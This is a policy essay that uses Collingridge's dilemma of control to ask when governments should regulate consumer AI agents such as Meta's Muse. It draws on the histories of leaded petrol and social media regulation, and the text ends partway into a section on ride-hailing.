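# Consumer AI Agents and the Timing of Government Intervention

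## The control dilemma and the way agents reach consumers

A personal AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that plans and carries out tasks for one person, such as booking a trip, buying something or sending messages. A chatbot would help a user word a reply to a colleague, whereas an agent can read the colleague's message, decide on an answer and send it. One agent that the public can install today is Muse, which Meta, the company behind Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, launched in the United States on 8 September 2026 for people aged 18 and over. Users write to Muse in its own app or in WhatsApp, and it can then send email, open a browser, fill in forms and, in Meta's phrase, "negotiate on their behalf", as Ortutay reported in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026).

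No public body in the United States had to approve Muse before its release. The country has no licensing agency for general-purpose software, and the consumer-protection and privacy laws that cover Muse apply mainly after release. Apple, a private company, did have to approve the iPhone app that Hall noted in *Meta AI launches Muse personal agent, including apps for iPhone and Mac* (2026), because it reviews apps before admitting them to its store. Muse had also reached the European Union by 7 December, according to *Meta's New Muse AI Agent is Now Available in the EU* (Giret, 2026). European law imposes more duties on such a product before launch, but none of them requires an authority to license it first.

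Muse is one of several consumer agents. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, launched agents called Dots on 29 September for subscribers to its more expensive plans (Blake, *OpenAI Dots Take on Meta Muse and Grok Bot*, 2026). On 2 December, it opened them to people who pay $20 a month (Bonifacic, *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*, 2026). OpenClaw, an open-source agent whose code anyone may copy and run, got iPhone and Android apps in June (Hale, *OpenClaw reveals iOS and Android mobile apps at last*, 2026) and became simpler to install in September (InfoQ, *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents*, 2026).

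A government that wants some influence over consumer AI agents has to decide when to intervene. If it acts early, it has little evidence of harm, but if it waits for that evidence, millions of people may already rely on the product every day. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the standard account of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) and called it the dilemma of control.

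### Information and power

To avoid a technology's unwanted effects, a society has to know that it does or will do harm, and has to be able to change the technology. Collingridge argued that these two conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on, change is possible, but nobody knows enough about the consequences to justify it. Later the consequences are plain, but by then, in Collingridge's words, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

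Collingridge used the car as his example. In 1908 a government could have changed the design and use of cars without much trouble, but it could not have foreseen smog, lead in petrol or dependence on a fuel that runs out. By the time Collingridge wrote, the problems were well known, but changing cars meant changing much else too. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, presents the argument as a formal dilemma. Either people try to control a technology by predicting its consequences, and fail because early predictions are unreliable, or they wait and react to the consequences, and fail because the technology has become hard to change.

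The information problem and the power problem need different remedies. Testing, research and monitoring can ease a lack of information, but they can't give a regulator legal authority or a legislature the votes it needs. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, defines the capacity to control as including technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support. A government that lacks only one of these may still be unable to act.

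Governments lose power over a technology as it becomes entrenched, meaning that investments, habits, dependent businesses and political support grow around it and make it hard to change. Collingridge emphasized interdependence most. Technologies develop around one another until changing one requires changing many. The car, for example, came to involve refineries, roads and the distance between homes and jobs. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds a political explanation. An innovation's benefits tend to be concrete, immediate and private, while its harms tend to be diffuse, delayed and collective. Each new user therefore has a reason to defend the product, while the people it harms may not yet know that they have anything in common.

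Genus and Stirling recover several other causes from Collingridge's work that people who cite him usually pass over. One is competition, because rival firms or countries that all believe in the same future compete to perfect one design and stop looking at alternatives. Another is dogmatism, his term for how experts and organizations with a stake in a technology shield it from criticism. He also described a "hedging circle" in energy planning, in which planners forecast generous growth in demand and build for it, consumers get used to the plentiful supply, and demand rises to meet the forecast, which then looks correct. Foxon (2002), in *Technological and institutional 'lock-in' as a barrier to sustainable innovation*, examines carbon-based energy in similar terms and treats institutions as part of what holds a technology in place. Economists use "lock-in" for an idea closely related to entrenchment,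 and they have modeled it mathematically.

### What Collingridge recommended

Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues point out in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) that Collingridge did not think the dilemma insurmountable. Much of his work concerns how to overcome it, though accounts of the dilemma often describe only the problem.

Collingridge had no hope of better prediction. A roulette player decides under risk, knowing the possible outcomes and their odds, and can calculate an expected gain. Collingridge argued that someone deciding about a new technology decides under ignorance and cannot even list the possible outcomes. Since mistakes are certain but unpredictable, he thought it sensible to choose technologies whose mistakes are cheap to correct. He called this quality corrigibility. A decision is highly corrigible if people can discover an error in it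 quickly and cheaply, if the error does little damage in the meantime, and if they can also correct it quickly and cheaply. He thought that choosing systems that are easy to control was the same as keeping future options open.

A system of many small units is easier to change than one with a few very large units. Genus and Stirling explain that Collingridge preferred options with low fixed costs when nobody could know the cost of a remedy in advance, because less money is lost if the decision turns out to be wrong. He also listed warning signs of an inflexible technology: long lead times, large units, high capital requirements and dependence on specialized infrastructure. He found these signs in nuclear power, large irrigation schemes, prefabricated tower blocks and the American space shuttle. He admitted that flexibility costs money, since small, adaptable systems usually give up economies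 of scale.

By these criteria, a software agent looks fairly easy to change. The models behind it need expensive data centres, but the product itself has a short lead time, and its maker can revise it often. Muse runs on virtual machines (computers simulated in software) that hold both the agent and the user's data, so Meta can presumably change the agent's behaviour for everyone remotely. However, OpenClaw's users can run their own copies, which nobody can recall. A change that is easy for the company may also be hard for a government to compel, and disruptive for users and businesses that have come to rely on the old behaviour.

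### The pacing problem

Collingridge's dilemma is distinct from the "pacing problem", the claim that law moves more slowly than technology, though people often confuse the two. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler et al., 2026) separates them and describes the pacing problem as a structural inability of legal institutions to keep up. The two problems compound each other. The paper observes that many risks of generative AI became apparent only once systems were in wide use, when policy was already behind.

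But solving either problem would leave the other in place. A parliament that could pass a law in an afternoon would have solved the pacing problem, but on the day a product launched it still would not know what the law should contain. Technologies that change slowly can also escape control. Lead stayed in petrol for half a century or more after the first warnings, even though legislatures had time to act. Faster procedures, such as emergency powers or rules that an agency can amend by itself, help only when someone already knows what to change.

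### Objections to the dilemma

Leaded petrol is also the best-documented reason to doubt the information half of the dilemma. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, reconstruct what followed. In 1922 a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would settle along busy streets. The Surgeon General asked General Motors whether anyone had looked into the public health effects. Midgley replied that the company had given the matter serious thought, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". Within two years the compound had killed about a dozen of the workers who made it, and New York State had banned the sale of leaded petrol.

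The BBC's *Why did we use leaded petrol for so long?* recounts that at a US federal conference in May 1925, Alice Hamilton, the country's foremost authority on lead, argued that leaded petrol was not worth the risk, while a vice-president of the company that sold the additive called it a "gift of God". According to Needleman and Gee, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson told the meeting that the poisoning would come on so slowly that almost every driver would be using the fuel by the time officials and citizens noticed the danger. This is more or less the dilemma Collingridge described 55 years later, except that Henderson already had the information. An alcohol additive that worked equally well was available, but the United States chose lead and other countries followed.

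The UCLA Law Review article explains that some harms are foreseeable because a new technology often does its damage through an old mechanism. Engineers can estimate what a novel engine will emit because the chemistry is already known, and most of the successes in environmental regulation since the 1970s are of this kind. In these cases, only the power problem remains of the dilemma. In 1925 the warnings competed with confident denials from industry, and Needleman and Gee write that almost nobody did independent research for decades afterwards. Genus and Stirling recall the "Kehoe problem", named after the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings set a mistaken threshold for safe exposure.

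Hindsight also makes it easy to overrate people whose warnings came true. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes scientists who feared catastrophe from early experiments in combining DNA and from new particle colliders. The work went ahead after expert reviews, with tighter laboratory rules for the DNA experiments, and the catastrophes did not happen. The article acknowledges that this could reflect good assessment or luck. A regulator in 1925 had no sure way to know whether Henderson's warning would prove correct.

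Leaded petrol and seat belts show that governments can control a mature technology. The phase-out of leaded petrol began in the 1970s, by which time the fuel was releasing about 200,000 tonnes of lead a year in the United States and as much again in Europe. Children's blood lead levels then fell quickly, and by 2012 nearly every country had stopped selling the fuel. The United States required seat belts in new cars from 1968, when the car had been a mass product for half a century. Both cases are consistent with the power half of Collingridge's dilemma, which says only that control becomes costly and slow. Control of leaded petrol was delayed by 50 to 70 years, and lead from the fuel is still in the soil.

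*Social Control of Technological Risks* finds the same pattern with exhaust fumes, where countries put millions of polluting cars on the road before they started to clean them up. It adds that catching up counts as success only if dealing with the damage can wait. It is hard to say how often societies catch up at all. According to *Technologies in Decline*, a book on how societies part with undesirable technology, scholars have mostly studied how new technologies arise and have only recently turned to how old ones end.

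Croy makes a more philosophical objection, that Collingridge treats ignorance as all or nothing. The consequences of the electric car of 1990 were far easier to forecast than those of the new car of 1908, even though nobody could foresee all of them. Most technologies fall somewhere in between. The objection also weakens Collingridge's remedy of flexibility. Flexibility costs money, so a developer has to decide how much of it to pay for, and that depends on how bad the mistakes are likely to be. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring it either. Because the remedy requires some ability to predict, Croy proposes a milder rule that at least some of the alternatives under development should be easy to correct.

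Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, observe that Collingridge is vague about what counts as "early" and "late". They also note that he pictures control as something an outside authority does to a technology, when researchers and other insiders shape it all along. They warn that his criteria, applied strictly, could stop people from developing new technologies at all.

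I think the dilemma still holds despite all this, but as a matter of degree. It depends on how much people knew at a given moment and how hard change would have been. Personal agents fall in the middle. Some of their harms are familiar, such as a payment to the wrong party or private mail in the wrong hands, and a competent official could have listed those before the first launch. Others depend on how people, shops and websites adjust once agents are common. *Social Control of Technological Risks* ranks such risks among the hardest to manage, with smartphones and social media as examples. It also lists artificial intelligence among the technologies too loosely defined for any single rule to fit.

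### Products that need permission

For some products, the law settles when government intervenes by requiring approval before they reach the market. A company that wants to sell a new medicine must first persuade a regulator with evidence from clinical trials. An aircraft maker needs a certificate for its design before the aircraft can carry passengers. Public procurement works differently because the buyer is a public body and can write its conditions into the contract, but someone must still agree before the product goes into use. Carvão and colleagues note that public funding and procurement have often steered a technology long before it was commercially viable.

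These gates address the information problem by making the developer produce information before many people are exposed, rather than by relying on foresight. The government can refuse approval until the developer has done so. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes further advantages in aviation: designs are highly standardized, technically competent organizations operate the aircraft, and everybody fears a crash, so hardly anyone opposes strict safety rules in principle.

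These safety requirements also came after the products were in use. Eguiluz and colleagues trace the American requirement for rigorous drug trials to thalidomide, a medicine that left more than 10,000 babies with severe malformations. The United States set up the Federal Aviation Administration in 1958, when flying was still dangerous. In 1959, a passenger in the US or Canada faced a 1 in 25,000 chance of a fatal crash at each departure, compared with about 1 in 29 million in the US or EU in recent years. Eguiluz and colleagues credit regulation for the improvement, but they are arguing a case, and engines, navigation and training improved over the same decades, so regulation explains only part of it.

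Controlling entry can also do harm by keeping out something useful. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026) compares two errors: the American restriction on stem-cell research in 2001, after which he says the country fell behind, and two decades of inaction on social media. Economists have models for weighing what is lost by waiting against the value of learning more.

Personal agents take another route, which may be called consumer-driven deployment. They spread through the choices of individual users, with no public buyer, licensing body or employer deciding first. Each user may sensibly judge whether the product is worth having for themselves, but nobody in the chain is responsible for considering what happens when ten million others make the same choice. The company comes closest, since it picks the date, the price and the countries. Chesterman makes this point about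 the most advanced AI in general, where a small number of private firms decide what to build, with what safeguards, and when to release it. OpenAI extended access from its expensive plans to the $20 plan in about nine weeks, a staged rollout of a kind, on its own schedule.

This route makes both halves of the dilemma harder. Without a check before release, much of the information about harm comes from people already using the product. Those users, and the businesses that serve them, also begin to entrench the product.

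### The infrastructure underneath

An agent is of little use without agent infrastructure, the shared protocols, identity systems, payment channels and access rules through which agents reach websites, services and each other. To book a flight, for example, an agent needs access to the airline's website, though the airline may prefer human visitors who look at its advertisements. Someone has to verify that the agent acts for the customer. The agent also needs a way to pay within a limit the customer has set, and if the airline has its own agent, the two need a common format for offers and acceptances.

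Parts of it already exist. OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026), the documentation for its October release, lists support for "MCP Apps". MCP, or Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools and data.

Infrastructure matters for timing because it can become entrenched at a different time from the products that use it. A user who dislikes Muse can switch to Dots in an evening. But if banks, shops and airlines have all built their systems around one way of identifying agents, replacing it means persuading all of them, which is the interdependence that Collingridge had in mind. Shared infrastructure can also make control easier, because a rule written into a shared payment channel could bind many agents at once, including ones whose makers no regulator has heard of.

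### Three questions for any case

Taken as a matter of degree, the dilemma yields three questions about any product at any moment in its spread.

An account of what was known on the date in question has to be based on what officials, the company and outside researchers knew or had been told by then, including warnings that later proved false. It also matters who held the information, because a company can know of a harm for years before a regulator does.

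A government's power to intervene depended on whether a statute granted it, whether an agency had the staff and technical skill to use it, whether a court or a higher level of government could take it away, and whether politicians would stand behind an order that annoyed many voters.

The number of downloads is a misleading measure of how many people already depended on the product, since many people try an app once and forget it. People depend on a product if they would lose income, contacts or a working routine if it changed. They can be drivers, sellers and software developers as well as users.

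## Social media, 1996 to 2026

Congress passed the first important American law on social media in 1996, eight years before Facebook existed, to protect companies that host what other people post. Social media is nonetheless the usual example of a technology that governments regulated too late.

### Two laws older than the platforms

In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an online service with message boards, could be liable for an anonymous user's defamatory post. Prodigy screened its boards for offensive language, and the court reasoned that this editing made it responsible for their contents, as a newspaper is for what it prints. CompuServe, a rival that did not screen posts, had won a similar case in 1991, so the safest policy for an online service was to leave everything up. Two members of Congress, Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, wrote Section 230 of the Communications Decency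 Act of 1996 to remove that incentive. Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of something another person posted, and a service does not become liable by removing material in good faith. The protection does not cover federal criminal law or intellectual property law.

About 40 million people worldwide used the internet in 1996. Legislators knew about defamation and pornography on message boards, and they put the internet's growth ahead of compensation for people harmed by posts. They could not have known about feeds that an algorithm assembles for each user. The courts then widened Section 230's protection. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court applied it even though the victim had told the company about the false posts. That ruling went further than was needed to solve the Prodigy problem.

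The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) followed in 1998, and Congress had some evidence for it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, had examined 212 children's websites and found that 89% collected personal information, while fewer than a tenth gave parents any control over it. COPPA requires a site to get a parent's consent before collecting data from a child under 13, but only if the site is aimed at children or its operator has "actual knowledge" of the child's age. This gave companies a reason not to find out how old their users were. The big platforms later asked for a date of birth and turned away anyone who admitted to being under 13. A child who lied got an account, and the company could say it hadn't known the child's age.

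### The FTC and Facebook, 2011 to 2019

Almost 850 million people a month were using Facebook by the end of 2011, according to the D.C. federal district court's opinion in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025). That November, the FTC accused the company of deceiving users about privacy. Among other things, it alleged that apps could collect posts and profile information a user had restricted to "friends only" if the user's friends had installed those apps. Facebook settled. It paid no fine, because the FTC generally can't impose one for a first offence of this kind, but it agreed to 20 years of outside privacy audits and promised to get users' consent before overriding their settings.

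In 2014 an academic's personality quiz collected data this way. About 300,000 people installed it, and it gathered information on up to 87 million people, most of whom had never seen the quiz but were friends of someone who had installed it. The data went to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The Guardian reported this in December 2015. The FTC announced an investigation in March 2018, after a former Cambridge Analytica employee's account put the story on front pages around the world. In the meantime, the auditors required by the settlement had judged Facebook's privacy controls effective.

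The FTC had itself described the loophole in 2011 and had a binding order against the company, so ignorance explains little of that delay. The agency lacked a thorough auditor and was slow to enforce the order.

In July 2019 the Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook, which then had about 2.4 billion monthly users, $5 billion for breaking their 2011 settlement. The fine was by far the largest privacy penalty anywhere at the time and equaled about 9% of Facebook's revenue for the previous year. Two of the five commissioners voted against the deal because it left the company's business of collecting data for advertising largely unchanged. The majority replied that the agency might have won less in court.

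Seven years later, a jury ruled on the same affair in a case New Mexico had brought under its own consumer-protection law. In September 2026 it found that Meta, Facebook's owner, had lied wilfully on 26 occasions about privacy, hate speech and related matters, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. The jury counted 43,899,720 violations, in a state of about two million people. At up to $5,000 each, the maximum penalty was $219 billion. The judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, plus 15% annual interest until it pays, according to Hendricks (2026), in *'No corporation is too powerful'*. Lawyers think Meta has a good chance of reducing the sum on appeal, as Knauth and Novak Jones (2026) report in *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*, but even a much smaller award would come more than a decade after the quiz.

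### Instagram and a market that moved

American law gives the government strong leverage over a merger for a short time. Companies must give notice of a large deal and wait before completing it, and the FTC can ask a court to block the deal because it may substantially lessen competition. The agency needs a persuasive forecast of that harm, but it doesn't have to show that any company already holds a monopoly.

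Facebook agreed to buy Instagram for $1 billion in April 2012. Instagram had 13 employees, about 30 million users and no revenue. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had discussed in emails how the purchase would neutralize a potential competitor. The FTC voted that August to close its review without objecting, and Zuckerberg told a congressional committee in 2020 that the agency had seen those emails before the vote. In 2014 the FTC also let Facebook buy WhatsApp, which had about 450 million users, for $19 billion. The European Commission cleared the WhatsApp deal, but in 2017 it fined Facebook €110 million for giving it misleading information about whether the company could link accounts on the two services.

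The FTC changed its mind in December 2020 and sued to undo both purchases. It claimed that since 2011 Facebook had held a monopoly in "personal social networking", meaning apps for keeping up with friends and family, and had protected that monopoly by buying rivals. Judge James Boasberg dismissed the first complaint but let an amended one proceed. He held a trial of more than six weeks in the spring of 2025 and ruled for Meta that November.

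The FTC was suing under a statute that lets it seek an injunction when a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. It argued that a past violation should be enough if the harm continued. Boasberg wrote that this might be a sensible scheme, but "it is not the one that Congress passed". The agency therefore had to prove that Meta had monopoly power in 2025, regardless of whether it had that power in 2012.

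The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that by 2025 Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook, and 7% of their time on Instagram, looking at posts from friends. They spent most of the rest on short videos from strangers, which an algorithm picks for each viewer. TikTok, which offered only such videos, launched in the United States in 2018 and had more than 170 million monthly American users by early 2025. Meta copied the format in 2020 with Reels. In an experiment, users with Reels spent almost 50% more time on Instagram than a control group without it. Once the court counted TikTok and YouTube as competitors, Meta's share of the market was too small for a monopoly. The law firm Hogan Lovells quotes Judge Boasberg as accepting that friends-and-family apps "may have been a market unto themselves" in 2012, 2014 or even 2020. He never ruled on whether the purchases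 had been anticompetitive.

The judgment supports two opposite conclusions about timing. One is that the FTC did not act when its case was strongest, and by the time it returned to the matter, the facts it needed no longer held. The other is that Facebook was less entrenched than its critics believed, as suggested by a newcomer creating in about five years the competition the agency wanted a court to restore. We still don't know what an independent Instagram would have become. Boasberg left open the possibility that Meta's apps are worse than they would have been with more competition, but observed that direct proof is elusive when the alternative is unknown, a problem that time alone doesn't solve. The FTC gave notice of an appeal in January 2026.

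### New rules in Europe and Britain

The European Union had a data-protection law from 1995, but the penalties were weak. In 2018 Britain's privacy regulator fined Facebook £500,000 over Cambridge Analytica, which was the maximum under the old law. The European Commission proposed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in January 2012, a few months before Facebook's shares began trading, and it applied from May 2018. It raised the maximum fine to 4% of worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches. Ireland's regulator used it in 2022 to fine Instagram €405 million over its treatment of teenagers' data, including settings that made their accounts public by default.

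Germany acted first on illegal posts. From 2015, its justice ministry tried voluntary commitments by the platforms, then commissioned tests of whether they were kept. In early 2017 the testers found that YouTube deleted 90% of the criminal content that ordinary users reported, Facebook 39% and Twitter 1%. Parliament passed the Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) that summer. From January 2018, platforms with more than two million registered users in Germany had to remove manifestly unlawful content within 24 hours of a complaint, and most other unlawful content within a week, or risk fines of up to €50 million. Critics warned that companies would delete lawful posts to be safe. The law probably did encourage this, since it penalized platforms for removing too little but not for removing too much. It is much harder to establish how many lawful posts were deleted, because the platforms removed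 most content under their own rules and counted those removals separately.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) largely replaced NetzDG. It focuses less on individual posts and more on how platforms work. Services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks their design creates, submit to outside audits and give researchers access to some data. This access directly addresses the information problem. The Commission proposed the law in December 2020, these services had to comply from August 2023, and the first fine, €120 million against X, came in December 2025.

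Britain took even longer. The government published its plans in April 2019, Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023, and the duties to protect children took effect in July 2025, more than six years after the plans. The death of Molly Russell, who took her own life in 2017 at age 14, did much to keep the bill from being dropped. In 2022 a coroner concluded that material about self-harm, some of which the platforms had recommended to her, had contributed to her death in more than a minimal way.

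### The dispute over harm to teenagers

Around 2017 the argument shifted from privacy and speech to mental health. The share of American high-school girls who reported persistent sadness or hopelessness rose from 36% in 2011 to 57% in 2021. The psychologists Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt blame smartphones and social media. They point out that the rise began when most teenagers were getting both, and that girls, who use social media more, did worse than boys. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal published internal Facebook research in which 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Meta replied that for most of the problems in the same survey, girls who struggled with them were more likely to say Instagram helped than hurt.

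Other researchers find the evidence weak. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and calculated that use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who has reviewed the field, stresses that causation may run the other way, with unhappy teenagers turning to social media. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that the research did not support the claim that social media had changed adolescent health across the population.

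Experiments and natural experiments avoid some of these problems. Facebook opened to one American college after another from 2004, which let Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compare students at colleges that had just got access with students at colleges still waiting. They found that access worsened mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the effect of losing a job. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid adults to leave Facebook for four weeks in 2018, and found them slightly happier at the end. Both effects are small, and neither study examined 14-year-olds on Instagram. For most of the period Braghieri and colleagues studied, Facebook did not have an algorithmic feed.

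Social media could seriously harm a minority of users even if its average effect is small, and much of the public dispute comes from confusing the two. A jury has to decide what happened to one plaintiff, but a parliament setting an age limit for everybody needs evidence about the whole population, and that evidence is weaker. The college study appeared in 2022, but researchers could have collected the information in 2006, when Facebook had only a few million users. Facebook was expanding in stages, and universities were already surveying students' mental health.

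### Australia's age limit

Australia's Parliament passed a law in November 2024 setting a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts, before the researchers had reached agreement. Since 10 December 2025, the main platforms have had to take reasonable steps to keep younger children from holding accounts, or face fines of up to A$49.5 million. Children and parents face no penalty. In January 2026 the government announced that companies had removed or restricted 4.7 million accounts.

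Surveys of children give a different impression. In July 2026 the online safety regulator, eSafety, published the first results of a two-year study, based on a survey of more than 4,000 people (The News International, *Most Australian teens still active on social media despite ban*, 2026). More than eight in ten teenagers were still using social media three months after the law took effect. The share of children with an account had fallen from 52% to 42%, with significant drops on YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok (Reuters, *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media*, 2026). Another study found that 85% of those aged 12 to 15 used social media (Stanciuc, *Australia's teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice*, 2026).

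The law restricts only accounts, so a child can still watch YouTube without logging in. The fall of ten percentage points in account ownership is therefore a better measure of compliance than social media use, and it means about four in five of the children who had accounts kept one. The regulator attributes much of this to weak age checks. Holt (2026), in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*, reports no statistically significant change in children's use of chatbots, though nearly 22% of children were on Pinterest, which the regulator had left off its original list.

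The platforms have urged caution about such early data, and the government is considering tougher powers and penalties, according to iTnews' *Social media firms urge caution on early Australia under-16 ban data*. Ministers compare the limit to a minimum drinking age, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online*. The comparison has some force, since plenty of teenagers drink and few people conclude that the age limit should go. It also suggests a fairer test than the first three months. A 14-year-old in December 2025 already had an account, followers and a group of friends to lose, so a fairer test is whether children who were nine or ten then, and had not yet joined, stay off in larger numbers. If they do, the early figures mostly measured how entrenched existing users were, and if they don't, the age checks are the problem.

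### The American trials of 2026

In the United States, courts acted where Congress had not. Thousands of families, school districts and states had sued the platforms, and their lawyers got around Section 230 by challenging the companies' product design, such as endless scrolling, notifications and visible like counts, rather than what other users had posted. In a briefing on its case, the New Mexico Department of Justice explains that it deliberately sued Meta over its conduct "in designing and maintaining its products" and not as a publisher.

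The first of the personal-injury cases to reach a verdict concerned a 20-year-old woman called Kaley, who had used social media compulsively since she was a small child. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial (Huamani and Ortutay, *Lawyers in landmark social media addiction trial make final appeals*). On 25 March a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube to blame for her depression and anxiety and awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70% (Michigan Public, *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million*, 2026). Meta responded that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". Google said that YouTube was a streaming platform, not a social media site. In June the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and both companies appealed in July.

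A day before that verdict, a jury in New Mexico found that Meta's treatment of young users had violated the state's consumer-protection law 75,000 times, and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, or $375 million. The judge then ruled that Meta's conduct was a public nuisance. His final judgment of 6 August brought the total to $942 million, according to Cibola Citizen's *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Pay $942 Million, Overhaul Youth Protections*. The state's justice department calls it the first judgment to reject Meta's Section 230 defence.

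However, the judge declined in 2026 to order Meta to verify the ages of children under 13. Fortune (2026) reports that he held that COPPA, which Congress passed in 1998 to protect children, blocked this remedy because it would have required collecting their personal data.

The largest case ended in a settlement. State attorneys general began investigating after the 2021 leak, 29 states sued in 2023, and the trial opened in Oakland on 18 August 2026. Eight days later, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion over ten years and to change its products. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) sets out the terms. Users under 18 will get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 am, which only a parent can lift. Meta must also hide like counts from them, offer a feed without algorithmic personalization,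 detect children under 13 and allow an independent auditor. A federal judge approved the deal that month, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

Some of the settlement's terms depend on Meta's rivals. The daily limit drops to one hour if other platforms accept similar terms. About 30% of the money reaches the states only if YouTube and TikTok adopt comparable safeguards and pay a matching sum, as Ortutay and Chan (2026) explain in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. These conditions protect Meta from losing teenagers to competitors with no limits and give the states a reason to pursue those competitors.

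A second Los Angeles trial did not get past jury selection because Meta settled on 30 October and Snap on 2 November, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*. Thousands of suits by individuals and school districts were still running in late August, according to *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy group in Washington. The trials have led to large payments, but the distinction between design and content could still be rejected on appeal. Defenders of Section 230 think the distinction is false, because endless scrolling would hook nobody if the posts were dull. If they are right, the verdicts could mean that any small forum that sorts its posts can be sued over what its members write. Some of the doubters also dislike Meta. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts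 Against Meta* (2026), which warns about the verdicts, begins by calling Meta a terrible company.

### Did governments act too late?

"Too late" fits some of these episodes much better than others. In 1996 Congress acted early. It chose to shield online services, knowing roughly how much this would harm victims of defamation. The Clinton administration made the same preference official a year later, when it stated in a policy paper that the private sector should lead on electronic commerce. The choice may have been wrong, but it was not a result of slow law-making.

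Lack of knowledge is a fair excuse for inaction in several cases. The FTC of 2012 could not have foreseen TikTok, and nobody then had good evidence about teenagers' mental health. The excuse is weaker for privacy after 2011, and for the design of teenagers' feeds after 2021, when newspapers reported Facebook's own research. The Kids Online Safety Act, which would have given platforms a duty of care towards minors, passed the US Senate by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House leadership never brought it to a vote. Given the size of the Senate majority, the obstacle was a lack of political will in the House.

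Governments sometimes lacked legal power too. In 2022, California required platforms to design their services with children in mind, but a federal judge blocked the law the next year on free-speech grounds. New Mexico's attorney general won both of his cases but still complained that the laws he had to use were badly outdated, News From The States reported. The consumer-protection statute had not been updated since 1970.

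The changes Meta agreed to in Oakland require no new technology, and California's attorney general expects them within months. The software was always easy to alter, much as Collingridge would have wanted. The delay was in getting someone with authority to demand the changes, which took five years from the leak.

Early restraint also brought benefits that would have been hard to get otherwise. Section 230 protects Wikipedia, customer reviews and hobby forums as well as Facebook, and a volunteer site could not afford to defend even the lawsuits it would win. The adults in Allcott's experiment typically wanted about $100 to give up Facebook for four weeks, which implies that the free product was worth a very large amount to its users in total. It's less clear that the law explains why the big platforms are American, since the United States also had more venture capital and a huge market in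 one language.

The $100 figure needs careful interpretation. In 2023, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that American students would want an average of $59 to leave TikTok if everyone else stayed, but would pay $28 to have everyone at their university leave, themselves included. Many of them were using the app because the others were. A government that took the app's popularity as a sign of approval would have misjudged that market, and the mistake would have become harder to see as more people joined.

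The benefits of Section 230 also did not justify leaving the rest of social media unregulated. Congress could have kept the protection for hosting other people's words and still, at almost any time after 2011, strengthened privacy law and regulated default settings, such as those that send a 13-year-old notifications at midnight. In 2018, it narrowed Section 230 itself for sites that facilitate prostitution. By then, a large industry had built its business on the 22-year-old law, which had become entrenched along with the technology.

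## Ride-hailing, 2010 to 2026

When Uber, a company that lets people summon a car by phone, started in San Francisco in 2010, taxis were among the most closely regulated businesses in American cities. The law set who could carry passengers for money, how many cars could do it and usually what they could charge. Unlike social media companies, which had grown with few rules written for them, Uber and its rival Lyft entered a market whose rules officials had enforced for decades. Regulators recognized the problem and issued the first orders to stop within four months of Uber's launch.

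### A city short of taxis

Most large American cities capped the number of taxis during the Great Depression to protect existing operators from new competitors. The permits, called medallions, stayed scarce long after the Depression ended. *How Ridesourcing went from 'Rogue' to Mainstream in San Francisco* (Flores Dewey and Rayle, 2016) draws on interviews with many of the officials and executives involved and describes how poor San Francisco's taxi service had become. In 2001, consultants made 588 test calls for a taxi, and only 237 cabs came. Luxor Cab's manager recalled losing 50,000 orders a month because he had no car to send. Cabs hardly ever went to Bayview, a neighbourhood in the southeast with the city's largest black population.

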